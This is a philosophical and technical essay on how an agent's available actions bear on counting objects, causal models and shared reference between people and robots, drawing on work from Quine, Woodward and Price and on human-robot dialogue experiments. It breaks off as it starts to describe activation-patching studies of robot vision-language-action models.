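The same mistake is easy to make with objects. If someone claims that the jar and lid are one object and dismisses every twist as breaking it instead of moving it, no action can show that there are two. Excluding the saw because it "breaks things" has the same fault, because you have to know what the objects are to know what counts as breaking them. A limit on time or force avoids this problem, since anyone can check it without a list of objects.

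### Four reasonable requirements

A more careful interpretation might seem to solve the problem. However, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any interpretation that meets these four requirements is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables:

- An action that produces exactly the results predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
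- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph excludes does not count as an intervention.

They also require any action that counts as setting a variable to give it the right distribution, but this requirement follows from the other four.

Suppose an action counts as intervention d. The action created no excluded dependencies, so some intervention b in the model, perhaps one that replaces every rule, reproduces its results exactly. The action therefore counts as b. It also still counts as d, because considering b doesn't change that. An action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d, like b, must predict the results that occurred. An action can therefore count as an intervention only if the model's prediction for it was correct.

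### Ways to make the model testable

An interpretation can avoid this only by giving up at least one requirement. It could count only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Under this interpretation, a model in which A causes B fails if some action sets A and also changes how B depends on A. The action counts as an intervention on A alone, so the model predicts B wrongly.

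An interpretation could also count an action as setting a variable whenever it gives that variable the intended distribution, even if it changes other things too. Omar's attempt that made A equal to 1 would then count as setting B to 5, and Sofia's model would be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues call this the single-node interpretation, because a model always passes if every action behaves like an intervention on one variable. It is strict because a single action that changes two variables can make an otherwise accurate model fail.

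Under interpretations like these, a larger action set makes a model harder to validate, because the model has to predict the results of more actions. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a simplified example about cholesterol. A person's heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are the levels of two kinds of cholesterol relative to the average. A researcher who records only total cholesterol, LDL + HDL, finds that the score is half a point higher for each extra unit and builds a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease.

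If the researcher can raise the total by one unit only by raising LDL and HDL by half a unit each, the score rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as the model predicts. If the researcher can also raise each one separately, adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2 and adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 1, though both raise the total by one unit. The model is therefore valid for a researcher who can only raise both equally, but not for one who can raise them separately. For someone who can't act at all, every model that fits the data is valid, because they have no action with which to test it.

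Another interpretation makes the test less strict by counting only the simplest action that sets a variable as intended. To find out how smoking affects the heart, for example, researchers would exclude volunteers who started exercising when they started smoking, because the exercise wasn't needed to start smoking. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, because counting how many of the model's own variables an action changes would make the definition circular again.

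Whether the model is valid can depend on how simplicity is measured. Suppose a person can walk to any of three places on the left or three on the right. On the left, the two outer places give a reward and the middle one gives a penalty, so a model based on random choices predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. The model is valid if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three places at random. But if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the person always goes to the middle place and gets the penalty, so the model fails. Similarly, the list of objects can change depending on whether a saw is limited by time, force or number of steps.

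Scientists usually settle such questions by relying on a shared sense of what a proper experiment looks like. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt this will be enough when a language model proposes the experiments and a person carries them out.

They also show that identifying the right variables does not guarantee a valid model. In their example, a program can recover two variables and the link between them from two actions, each of which changes the rule for one variable. A third action, which the program never saw, changes both rules, so the recovered model fails the single-node test. Likewise, *BISCUIT* needs only a small number of actions to tell variables apart, but this does not guarantee that its model will stay valid when the agent gains new actions.

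### What carries over to objects

The partition model and causal validity both require a condition to hold for every action in a set, so adding actions can make the requirement harder to meet but never easier. For example, the claim that a jar and its lid are one object holds for an agent that can only push, but fails once the agent can also twist the lid. Similarly, the claim that each unit of total cholesterol adds half a point fails once someone can raise LDL alone.

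Jørgensen and colleagues also conclude that there is no unique causal representation. Whether a set of variables counts as a causal representation depends on the interpretation and the interventions of interest. Even a representation that is always zero counts, so a useful one must meet further conditions, such as keeping most of the information in the data. Listing objects likewise requires a reason for choosing one level of the hierarchy over another.

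Every action set has exactly one partition, but it may have no valid causal model. In the cholesterol example, under the single-node interpretation, no valid model can have total cholesterol cause heart disease or heart disease cause total cholesterol. In the urn example, adding the two-step action leaves no causal direction, whereas adding a sequence of steps to the partition model can at most split some cells.

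New actions can also favour a coarser causal model. Suppose a variable X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and some noise. If an agent can set X₁ or X₂ but not both at once, the model with all three variables is valid under the single-node interpretation. If it can also set both at once, that model fails, but a simpler one with only two variables, X₃ and the sum X₁ + X₂, remains valid. By contrast, a robot that can sweep the jar and plate across the table together has not shown that they are one object, because it can still move each of them alone.

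Sofia's excuse is also less plausible for objects. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that tracing the wiring of a physical device sometimes shows which part an action affects, but that this doesn't work for abstract quantities such as a country's gross national product. A camera can usually show whether a gripper touched the lid or the jar. The excuse becomes plausible again if the action has effects that are hard to see, as when a push on the jar also shakes the table.

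The partition model handles things that nobody can move less well than causal models do. Janzing and Garrido Mejia require at least one elementary action for each variable, and Jørgensen and colleagues object that this may be too strict. If a background factor affects both who gets a medical treatment and who recovers, a causal model needs to include it to predict what the treatment will do, even if no available action can change that factor. A causal model can also distinguish two such factors if someone can measure each one. The partition model uses only motion, so it puts the table and the wall in one cell however different they look.

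## Whether objects are relative to the agent

To an agent that can only push, a jar and its lid are one object. To an agent with two grippers they are two. It is tempting to conclude that the number of objects in a room depends on who is in it, but that could mean any of three things:

- The evidence claim: which boundaries an agent can discover depends on what it can do.
- The representation claim: which objects an agent represents, and plans with, depends on what it can do.
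- The existence claim: which objects there are depends on what the agent can do.

The evidence claim is true, although watching weakens it. A robot that can't twist a lid can still see somebody else do it.

The representation claim is true of some machines. For example, the encoder in *Sensorimotor World Models* left out a dot that moved at random, because the agent could not control it. The claim is false of the chicks in Wood's experiments, which recognised objects they had never been able to move. It also seems false of people, since someone whose hands are too weak to open a jar still thinks of the lid as a separate thing.

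In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Huw Price (2014) quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who describes three kinds of agent. The most limited kind grasps only that its own actions have regular effects. The second also grasps that other agents can produce the same effects, and the third that the same relationships occur in nature when nobody acts. The encoder that dropped the dot is like the first kind, while a robot that learns about lids by watching a person is like the second.

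### From evidence to existence

Suppose a robot that can only push encounters a real jar with a screw-on lid and a dummy jar cast in one piece and painted to match. The robot gets the same evidence about both, because each slides as a unit. But only the real jar has a thread under its lid, and this difference exists before anyone twists either one. The robot's abilities can therefore limit its evidence without determining what objects are there.

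The existence claim follows from the evidence claim only with a further premise, such as that no boundary exists unless the agent could discover it. This premise is hard to believe when "the agent" is one particular robot, because fitting that robot with a second gripper would then add an object to the window.

Another candidate premise defines "object" as whatever the agent can move as a unit. The partition model supplies this premise if one reads its rule as stating what objects are, rather than what an agent can tell apart. The existence claim then follows from the definition alone, without the evidence claim, so the definition needs defending. Philosophers have debated a similar definition of causes for decades.

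### Causes as means for an agent

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price propose that an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. A barometer's reading and a storm are correlated because air pressure affects both. But turning the needle by hand would not bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

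Menzies and Price compare causes to colours. On the theory of colour they use, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. This definition mentions observers, but it doesn't imply that sunsets were colourless before anything had eyes, because we apply our present standard to those sunsets. Similarly, the definition of a cause can mention agents without implying that nothing caused anything before agents existed.

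Neither philosopher applies the account to the boundaries of objects, but one can infer that two pieces of matter would be separate objects if a free agent could move one without the other. The definition refers to *a* free agent, not to whichever agent is present, so it is less relativist than it may seem. Menzies and Price even argue that agents with different capacities would recognise the same range of possible causal relations, provided that they reason by analogy from what they can do. The only exception they see is a being that cannot act at all, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Applied to jars, the 1993 account does not support the idea that different objects exist for a pushing robot and a twisting robot.

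Price later moved closer to that idea. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that other creatures could share our causal concepts but apply them to different things, because their circumstances differ from ours. He compares these concepts to the word "foreigner". People on each side of a border mean the same thing by it but apply it to each other, and neither side is mistaken. Foreigners are still real, and there are facts to discover about how many there are and where they live.

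Treating objects as relative to the agent is probably the best defence of the existence claim. "One object", like "foreigner", would apply to different things depending on the speaker, so the pushing robot and the twisting robot could both be right about the jar.

Price's main example, however, does not carry over to objects. It concerns creatures in a region where the thermodynamic arrow of time is reversed, so that they remember what we call the future and regard our causes as effects. Whether two things move together does not depend on the direction of time. If a film of a jar sliding and then losing its lid is played backwards, the jar and lid still move together in the first part and separately in the second. These creatures would disagree with us about causes but could divide what is on the table into the same objects.

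When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because nobody regards that visit as a serious possibility. Woodward concedes that this makes ordinary causal judgments slightly subjective. Price takes it as an everyday case of agents with different viewpoints drawing different causal conclusions. SpelkeBench excludes kitchen sinks as immovable, which depends on a similar judgment that a visit from a plumber is not a serious possibility.

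If viewpoints can differ in such ways, two conflicting claims might both be true. *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (Popa, 2016) defends the agency view against this worry, arguing that the truth of causal claims does not vary arbitrarily if all agents share the same perspective. For objects, that condition holds only if agents count them by a shared standard, which their own action sets do not provide.

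### Interventions without an agent

Woodward keeps the link between causes and manipulation but removes the agent. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he defines an intervention entirely by its causal features, and he explains the definition again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. An event is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions. Here X is the motion of the jar and Y the motion of the lid:

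- The event alone determines how the jar moves.
- The event does not move the lid by a route that bypasses the jar.
- Nothing that causes the event also affects the lid by such a route.
- The event leaves the other causes of the lid's motion as they were.

A gust of wind or a falling branch could meet all four conditions, but a robot's push might not, because it could also shake the table and so move the lid directly. Woodward uses a medical example to show why free action isn't enough. A doctor freely gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the drug did not cause it.

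Woodward doesn't discuss the boundaries of objects in these terms either. The natural extension of his account is that two pieces are separate if some intervention would move one without the other, whoever or whatever carries it out. By this test, the lid is separate from the jar even when the only robot in the room can only push.

Woodward argues that it would be "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our ability to manipulate something creates the connection we exploit. Similarly, giving a robot a second gripper doesn't create the thread on the jar's lid. A relativist can accept this and still hold the existence claim. A traveller becomes a foreigner by crossing a border, without any change in their body, and the jar could likewise become two objects instead of one without any change in the glass.

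This answers the charge of magic, but it doesn't show that "object" works as "foreigner" does. Ismael (2015) offers a test in *How do causes depend on us?*. Anyone who can use "foreigner" properly knows that it picks out different people in different countries, but people can use "cause" well without suspecting that its direction might depend on them. When Ismael described time-reversed creatures to students and friends, most had no firm intuition about whether effects came before causes for those creatures or the creatures just used the words differently. The poll was informal, but it suggests that ordinary usage has no rule for such cases.

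By the same test, what counts as an "object" does not depend on the speaker's abilities. People don't say that a jar and its lid are one object for someone whose hands are too weak to separate them. People do knowingly count differently for different purposes. A shop counts a jar of jam as one item, while a recycling plant that separates glass from metal counts two.

### Continental plates, stars and mountains

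Things that nobody can move are a problem for any account that begins with agents. Menzies and Price give the example of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Friction between continental plates caused the earthquake, but no one can move a plate. They considered saying that an ideal agent could have moved the plates, but rejected this because some things change when an agent tests them. For example, warm fingers would melt a snowflake on a sleeve before they could lift it, yet the snowflake and the sleeve are still separate objects.

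They appeal to resemblance instead. An agent can bring about one event by means of another because of certain intrinsic features of the situation, which they take to be non-causal. If the plates share those features with a model that seismologists can manipulate, we may infer that friction between the plates causes earthquakes. On this approach, a star would count as an object because it resembles things we can move as a unit.

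Woodward objects that small models often fail to "scale up", because processes that hardly matter in the model can dominate in the full-size system. A model resembles the plates in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both. That resemblance is itself causal, so Menzies and Price can't use it to explain causation in non-causal terms.

The objection is even stronger for objects. A balloon's worth of hot hydrogen flies apart unless something contains it, but a sun's worth holds together under its own gravity, so a small sample of a star would wrongly suggest that the star is not a unit. Comparing a mountain with a half-buried boulder of the same outline could lead to the opposite error, because a crane can lift the boulder out but the mountain has no underside. To choose the right comparison, one already has to know what holds each thing together and what attaches it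 to its surroundings.

Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone assumes that causes operate inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where no one will ever intervene. Either non-causal similarities justify this assumption or some general principle does, such as that moving an experiment elsewhere makes no difference, and Menzies and Price can use either justification. This is a good reply on how we come to know about remote causes, but it doesn't rescue the 1993 attempt to define causation by way of resemblance. Price gives up that reductive aim in the 2014 paper.

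Astronomers can often count stars more simply by waiting for them to move. They can tell that some points of light are pairs of stars because the lines in the spectrum split when one star approaches and the other recedes, then rejoin. This is a natural experiment in Woodward's sense, or close to one.

Natural motion can also mislead. Pluto and its moon Charon keep the same faces towards each other and stay at a nearly constant distance, so they turn like the two ends of a dumbbell. A program that grouped points by rigid motion would count them as one object, although their centres are about 19,600 kilometres apart. An impact on Charon could show that they are separate, but astronomers already know this without one.

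In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened its orbit around the asteroid from about 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. Astronomers had counted two bodies since 2003. If an object existed only when people could move it independently, Dimorphos would have come into existence when people became able to hit it. A relativist who says there were two bodies all along has to appeal to something other than what people could do in 2003.

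Two pots too heavy for a robot to move are a much easier case. On Woodward's account, they are separate objects because something could move each of them alone. The robot only lacks evidence that they are separate.

### Hacking and the case for electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave manipulation a different role, as grounds for believing in things scientists can't see. He argued that scientists who use electrons as a tool, for example by spraying them onto a metal ball to change its charge, have to believe in electrons. They can keep this belief through many changes in their theories of what an electron is. According to Hacking, experimenting on something isn't enough to justify believing in it, because the supposed thing might not exist.

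In this argument, being able to manipulate something is a reason to believe it exists, not a condition for its existence. The argument also has little bearing on individuation, since a physicist can spray electrons without knowing how many there are or where one ends.

In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), Hacking considers things too remote to use as tools. He acknowledges that his 1983 argument doesn't apply beyond our galaxy and leaves open whether there are other grounds for belief, but he still argues for antirealism in astrophysics. His main case is gravitational lenses, which are masses that bend the light of things behind them. Shapere replies in *Astronomy and Antirealism* (1993) that neither Hacking's science nor his philosophy implies this conclusion.

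Shapere seems right, at least about Hacking's 1983 argument. If using something as a tool is a sufficient reason to believe in it, then being unable to use it removes one reason and leaves any others in place. To reach antirealism, Hacking also needs the premise that nothing else could be a sufficient reason. An argument that a boundary doesn't exist because a robot's evidence is limited has the same gap.

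Other philosophers have proposed reasons for belief that apply more widely. *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* (Allzén, 2023) compares two of them. Nancy Cartwright holds that a causal explanation succeeds only if the cause it names is real, so accepting the explanation means believing in the cause. Anjan Chakravartty holds that we should believe in properties that causal processes connect to our instruments, and believe more strongly the more causal contact we have with them. Manipulation is at the strong end of this scale, and mere detection is nearer the weak end.

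Allzén argues that neither account allows belief in black holes, although both seem as if they should. In the early 1970s, the Uhuru satellite found Cygnus X-1, a flickering X-ray source that turned out to be one of a pair and to have a large mass in a small region. If Allzén is right, a person has to give up either these accounts or black holes. The case for black holes is extremely strong, so the argument seems to be a better reason to doubt the accounts.

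### What "in principle" allows

The definition by Schölkopf and colleagues includes the words "in principle", which make it less dependent on any one agent's abilities. How much less depends on which interventions count as possible.

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides by another route. Bringing in another massive body to shift the moon, for instance, would affect the tides directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward argues that this doesn't matter, because Newton's theory predicts what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. He counts an intervention as possible if its result can be worked out from well-supported science, even if no physical process could carry it out.

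The table applies four readings of "possible" to three pairs. "Separate" means that a permitted intervention would move one member of the pair without the other.

| Which interventions count | Jar and lid | Two halves of a plate | Pluto and Charon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those a pushing robot can make | together | together | together |
| Those some living person can make | separate | separate | together |
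| Those that are physically possible | separate | separate | separate |
| Those whose results science can predict | separate | separate | separate |

Most people would say that the lid is separate from the jar, that the plate is one object, and that Pluto and Charon are two. No row gives this set of answers. In the last two rows, what counts as an object no longer depends on one agent, but the plate no longer counts as one object, because the saw is allowed again and could cut it in two. The division would stop only at things like electrons, which nothing known can split. Woodward's reading doesn't even require a saw, because physics can predict what would happen if the left half of the plate were suddenly ten centimetres further left.

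Changing which agents count won't produce the ordinary list of objects, because neither "this agent can separate them" nor "something could separate them" measures how easily things can be separated.

At the other extreme, the universe as a whole can't be one object by this test, because nothing outside it could move it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly writes about causes that, in a model of the whole universe, "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". Philosophers dispute whether this rules out causal claims about the whole universe, but defining objects by separate movement does seem to require something for them to be separate from.

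### Separations in the world and limits in the agent

A view between Price's and Woodward's is that the world fixes how hard it is to separate any two things, while an agent's abilities and interests determine which separations it keeps track of. The partition model's effort hierarchy can be read this way, since the effort needed to separate two pieces depends on the world, while the agent counting the pieces sets the effort limit.

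If effort means force or energy, it is a property of the jar, because the lid's resistance to turning is the same for every agent. But effort measured in time depends partly on the agent's ability, since one person unscrews a lid in five seconds and another in thirty.

Ismael proposes a similar account of causation, in which Price is right about why we have causal concepts and why they suit creatures like us, but Woodward is right that causal claims are about the world and not about us. Ismael compares this to simultaneity in the theory of relativity. Observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, yet each can work out the other's answer from a structure they share. An account of this kind needs a description of the shared structure and of what fixes each viewpoint. Ismael finds no clear and agreed description of that structure for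 causes. For objects, the efforts needed to separate things are a plausible candidate, and the limit fixes the viewpoint.

DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, defends the related position that people identify causes through their concerns and practices, but the causal relation itself is objective. DeWitt also argues that Price's case for perspectivalism depends on an unacceptable premise, and that Ismael's view is compatible with this realism.

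The middle view inherits the problem that different measures of effort can give different lists of objects, even for something as simple as a jar. Turning a tight lid may take several joules. Glass is brittle, and a clean crack takes only about 8 joules per square metre of new break. A jar 25 centimetres around with walls 3 millimetres thick has a cross-section of 0.00075 square metres, so in theory 0.006 joules would be enough to crack it in two around the middle. Measured by energy, the jar divides more easily into top and bottom than into jar and lid. Measured by whether the parts can be put back together, it divides more easily into jar and lid. The result of each measure is a fact about the jar, but only somebody's interests can make one measure more important than another, such as the interest that people who keep food in jars have in being able to close them again.

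Counting mountains depends even more on people's interests. Separating a mountain from the ground beneath it is no easier than separating a slice of the mountain from the rest, so the effort hierarchy gives no boundary at the foot, and a mountain is not an object in this sense. People count mountains by a different fact. Climbers often treat a summit as a separate peak only if a walker would have to descend more than a certain height before reaching higher ground. If two summits stand at 3,000 and 2,950 metres and the pass between them is at 2,900, the lower one has a drop of 50 metres. A club that requires a drop of 30 metres counts two peaks, and a club that requires 100 counts one. Both clubs can measure the same drop, and they differ only in how large a drop they require.

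James Gibson similarly treats an object's uses, but not its boundaries, as relative to the animal. *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) introduces affordances, the things an environment offers an animal, such as a surface to stand on or a stone to throw. These depend on the animal's body. An object is graspable, for example, only if two opposite surfaces are closer together than the span of the hand. But Gibson defines a detached object without mentioning an animal, as one completely surrounded by air or water, so that it can move without any surface breaking. A pebble's detachment therefore gives it the same boundary for an ant and an elephant, though neither can do with it what a person can.

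If the middle view is right, the existence claim is false as stated, but something close to it is true. The question of how many objects are on the table has no answer until somebody sets a measure and a limit. The limit need not be the speaker's own. A person with weak hands can count by what ordinary hands could do, and so count the jar and its lid as two objects, as a stronger person does. A robot that can only push could do the same if it had some way to learn what hands can do.

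## How a person and a machine can refer to the same object

A robot that can only push could learn about lids from the way people talk. If someone asks it to put the lid away, the request implies that the lid can be moved without the jar. But the robot first has to work out what "lid" refers to, and it can't do that just by hearing the word while somebody points at a closed jar.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

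The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagines a linguist learning an unfamiliar language from scratch. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But the speaker would use the word on the same occasions if it meant a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, because all three are always in view together.

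Pointing doesn't settle which object a person means, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a part of the rabbit and at a brief stage of its existence. A finger on the lid of a closed jar points at both the lid and the jar.

Quine accepts that the linguist could learn more by asking questions about identity and number, such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the linguist touches the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and the speaker answers yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the linguist needs to know which phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase they used means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would also answer yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. The linguist can keep almost any translation of "gavagai" by changing how they translate the words for identity and number.

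Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that some of these translations fail when "gavagai" combines with other words. Williams (2007) sets out the argument in *Gavagai again*. Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. If "white" applies to anything white, a brown rabbit with a white foot has a white rabbit part, so people should call it a white rabbit. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit no longer counts as white, but neither does a white house. If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, the house counts as white, but so does the brown rabbit, because its toes are parts of a white foot.

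Evans also held that a word should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. People who say "rabbit" keep track of where a rabbit ends, but not where an arbitrary part of it ends. According to Williams, Evans seems to have derived this from a more basic demand that theories of meaning be simple.

Evans conceded that a cleverer translation might still save Quine's argument, and Williams builds one. In Williams's translation, a part counts as white if the whole it belongs to is white, and which whole that is depends on the conversation. A toe on a brown rabbit's white foot therefore counts as white when people are discussing feet, but not when they are discussing rabbits.

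A case from the philosopher Jerry Fodor is harder to handle. Part of a rabbit's ear is both a rabbit part and an ear part. If "rabbit" and "ear" applied to parts, "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true, but English speakers would reject it. Williams treats this as a serious problem for the "rabbit part" translation but finds no similar problem for "rabbit stage". Word usage therefore gives fairly good grounds for translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" instead of "rabbit part", but much weaker grounds for preferring "rabbit" to "rabbit stage".

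### What handling things together can settle

Suppose the linguist and the speaker can also pass things to each other. When asked for one gavagai, they hand over a whole rabbit, and when asked for two, they hand over two rabbits rather than one rabbit with two ears. This looks like good evidence that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits.

Quine could answer that handing over a rabbit, like pointing to one, does not settle what "gavagai" refers to, because anyone who hands over a rabbit also hands over its parts and its current stage. Counting does not settle it either, since "two gavagai" might mean "parts of two different rabbits". No action can separate a rabbit from its undetached parts, because a part is no longer undetached once somebody cuts it off.

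A learner might wonder whether "lid" means the lid or the whole closed jar. Handling the jar together can show which is right, because the two meanings call for different actions. If a person asks for the lid and receives the closed jar, they can unscrew the lid, keep it and hand the jar back. Differences like this matter most between a person and a robot. By contrast, a robot that used "jar" to mean "jar stage" (a jar at one moment in time) would fetch the same things as one that used it to mean "jar".

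A robot that can't unscrew lids is in a worse position, because it would hand over the closed jar whichever meaning it had learned.

### Translating between two partitions

Suppose for now that, in the partition model, the person and the machine can each refer only to objects they can move separately and to combinations of those objects. The machine can then pick out one of the person's objects if and only if that object is a union of the machine's cells. It can pick out everything the person names if its partition refines the person's.

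For example, a person who can only push things uses "jar" for the jar with its lid on. A machine with two grippers counts the jar and the lid as separate objects, but it can still translate the person's word as "jar and lid together".

Even when a correct translation exists, the machine still has to identify it. The machine with two grippers has five cells, which it can combine in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. If the person points at the jar, that leaves the 16 combinations that include it. A machine that also has a screwdriver has eight cells and 255 combinations, 128 of which include the jar. More abilities make a correct translation more likely to exist, but they also add wrong ones to rule out.

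If the machine has fewer abilities than the person, it cannot make some of the distinctions the person can. A machine that can only push has three cells, which give seven combinations. The person with two hands has 31 combinations, so 24 of them have no exact equivalent for the machine.

A machine cannot follow the instruction "Put the lid away" exactly if it groups the lid and the jar into a single cell. No cell lies entirely within the lid, so if the machine moves only what certainly belongs to the lid, it moves nothing. If it moves the whole cell, it also puts away the jar of jam, which somebody may still need for breakfast.

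With a prohibition, it is safer for a machine to avoid too much than too little. A machine told "don't touch the lid" still obeys if it leaves the whole jar alone.

The person and the machine may also each have an ability that the other lacks. Suppose someone has bolted the jar to a wooden stand. The person can unscrew the lid but has no spanner, and so counts the lid as one object and the jar with its stand as another. The machine has a spanner but can't unscrew lids, so it counts the jar with its lid as one object and the stand as another. These partitions cross, because the person's "jar with stand" and the machine's "jar with lid" overlap but neither contains the other. The whole assembly is the only thing that both can pick out.

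By pooling what they know, a person and a machine can list the lid, the jar and the stand separately, even though neither alone could have separated the jar from the other two. Without pooling, each can translate everything the other names only if each partition refines the other, which means that the two partitions are identical.

### Referring to things one cannot move

This model is too strict, because people often refer to things they can't move. Someone without a screwdriver can't take a shelf off the wall but can still say that it is dusty. A machine can learn about lids from videos of people opening jars, from labelled pictures and from text, even if its gripper can't turn one.

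People's choice of names also depends on more than what they can move. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) had 465 people write instructions for recreating 2,000 computer-generated drawings and block towers. The drawings were made of simple lines and curves, and the towers of rectangular blocks. People often used words for larger parts, such as "drawer" and "knob" for furniture, instead of describing each line or block. They might call a circle a knob in one kind of drawing and a wheel in another.

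The researchers compared these words with several possible sets of parts. For each set, they calculated a cost:

cost = number of parts in the set + average number of steps needed to describe an object

Suppose a set has only 2 kinds of block, and a typical tower takes 40 steps to describe. Adding the parts and steps gives a total of 42. A set of 12 parts, including windows and doors, might shorten the description to 8 steps, for a total of 20. A set of 60 parts might need only 2 steps, but its total would be 62. For most kinds of object in the study, the sets with the lowest totals also best predicted people's words, and they usually contained parts of medium complexity, such as a wheel or a window.

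Unlike a block in a real tower, a drawn wheel doesn't move separately from the rest of the drawing. Names therefore seem to depend partly on which parts recur across many objects. Participants in the study didn't handle any objects, so it leaves open how much handling matters for the names of household objects.

A better model would give the machine one list of the things it can move separately and a longer list of the things it can tell apart by any means. If the lid is only on the longer list, the machine can interpret the request and detect that it can't carry it out. It could then ask whether to put the whole jar away or leave it. If the lid is on neither list, the machine can't detect that "lid" and "jar" are meant to refer to different things.

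### Early experiments with mismatched views

In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014), Chai, She and colleagues at Michigan State University studied what happens when a robot sees a scene much less well than the person talking to it. They placed ten everyday objects between a person and a small humanoid robot. The person had a sheet with made-up names for six of the objects and had to teach the robot which name belonged to which object. The dialogue ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names. The researchers stopped it early if the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes.

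The researchers controlled how many objects the robot failed to recognise and varied how it replied. In some dialogues it only accepted or rejected what the person had told it, for example with "Got it". In others it also described what it saw, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". It pointed at the object in both cases. Each of the 24 participants held four dialogues, which gave 24 dialogues in each condition.

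| Objects the robot failed to recognise | Robot's replies | Dialogues the person thought had succeeded | Correct names in those dialogues, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30% | Short | 17 of 24 | 3.47 |
| 10% or 30% | With description | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |
| 60% or 90% | Short | 14 of 24 | 2.36 |
| 60% or 90% | With description | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |

People were much more likely to believe they had succeeded when the robot gave short replies. Yet in those dialogues, the robot had learned fewer than half of the names when its vision was poorest. Chai and colleagues conclude that describing what the robot sees lets people notice misunderstandings.

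That is probably part of the explanation, but the longer replies also introduced new phrases for the robot's language program to track. With the poorest vision, the program correctly tracked what phrases referred to 74% of the time after short replies and 61% after long ones. Some of the longer dialogues may have failed because the program lost track of what phrases referred to, not because the person became more careful. The averages for long replies also come from only six dialogues each, and the overall effect of reply length on correct names was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

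The researchers repeated the 53 unfinished tasks with a person correcting the language program. In the repeats that people thought had succeeded, the robot learned 4.50 names with long replies and 3.25 with short ones when its vision was poorest. With better vision, long replies gave no advantage. This supports their main conclusion, because a description can reveal a misunderstanding only if one has occurred.

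The group also studied the opposite task, in which the machine describes an object and the person has to find it. Fang, Doering and Chai (2014), in *Collaborative Models for Referring Expression Generation in Situated Dialogue*, report that a standard method succeeded over 80% of the time when the program and the person had the same information about a scene. When the program relied on its own faulty vision, which missed some objects and misidentified others, the success rate fell to a little over 40%.

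A program can describe an object in steps. To point out a yellow object, it might first mention a red pepper that is easy to find, then a group of three objects below the pepper, then the yellow object on the right of that group. This raised success by 6 percentage points over earlier methods. Waiting for the person to confirm each step before going on raised it by 21 points.

In *Embodied Collaborative Referring Expression Generation in Situated Human-Robot Interaction*, Fang, Doering and Chai (2015) then tested the stepwise method on a real robot that could also point. Its vision program was deliberately crude and misrecognised or wrongly divided about 73% of the objects. Twenty-four people played 24 games each. They found the right object in 50% of games when the robot used only words, and in 76% when it could also point.

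The researchers also varied how the robot learned whether the person was following. Each figure below comes from 72 games.

| Feedback from the person | Words only | Words and pointing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 79% |
| Answers of "yes" or "no" | 53% | 88% |
| Direction of gaze | 40% | 72% |
| Gaze and answers | 47% | 67% |

Pointing helped regardless of the kind of feedback. The evidence for spoken answers is weaker. They raised success by 9 points when the robot could point, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, even treating all the games as independent. Without pointing, success was slightly lower with spoken answers than with no feedback. Gaze made results worse, partly because the eye tracker often recorded a neighbouring object when people moved their heads.

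These success rates can't be used to predict how well robots with modern vision would do. The experiments also differ from Quine's problem because the person had to pick one of ten separate objects, and pointing works well for that. If the robot had pointed at a closed jar, the person would still have had to decide whether the robot was referring to the jar or the lid.

*Open Challenges on Generating Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) listed using context, taking the user's point of view and recovering from misinterpretation among the problems still open.

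### How a robot's network selects the object it hears named

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that produces arm movements from camera images and a written instruction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces how three of these models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, turn an object's name into a movement towards it.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies some of a network's internal values from one run into another to see how the output changes. They measured how far the arm's planned path shifted towards the other object, on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means a full shift to the path the arm would take if asked for that object.

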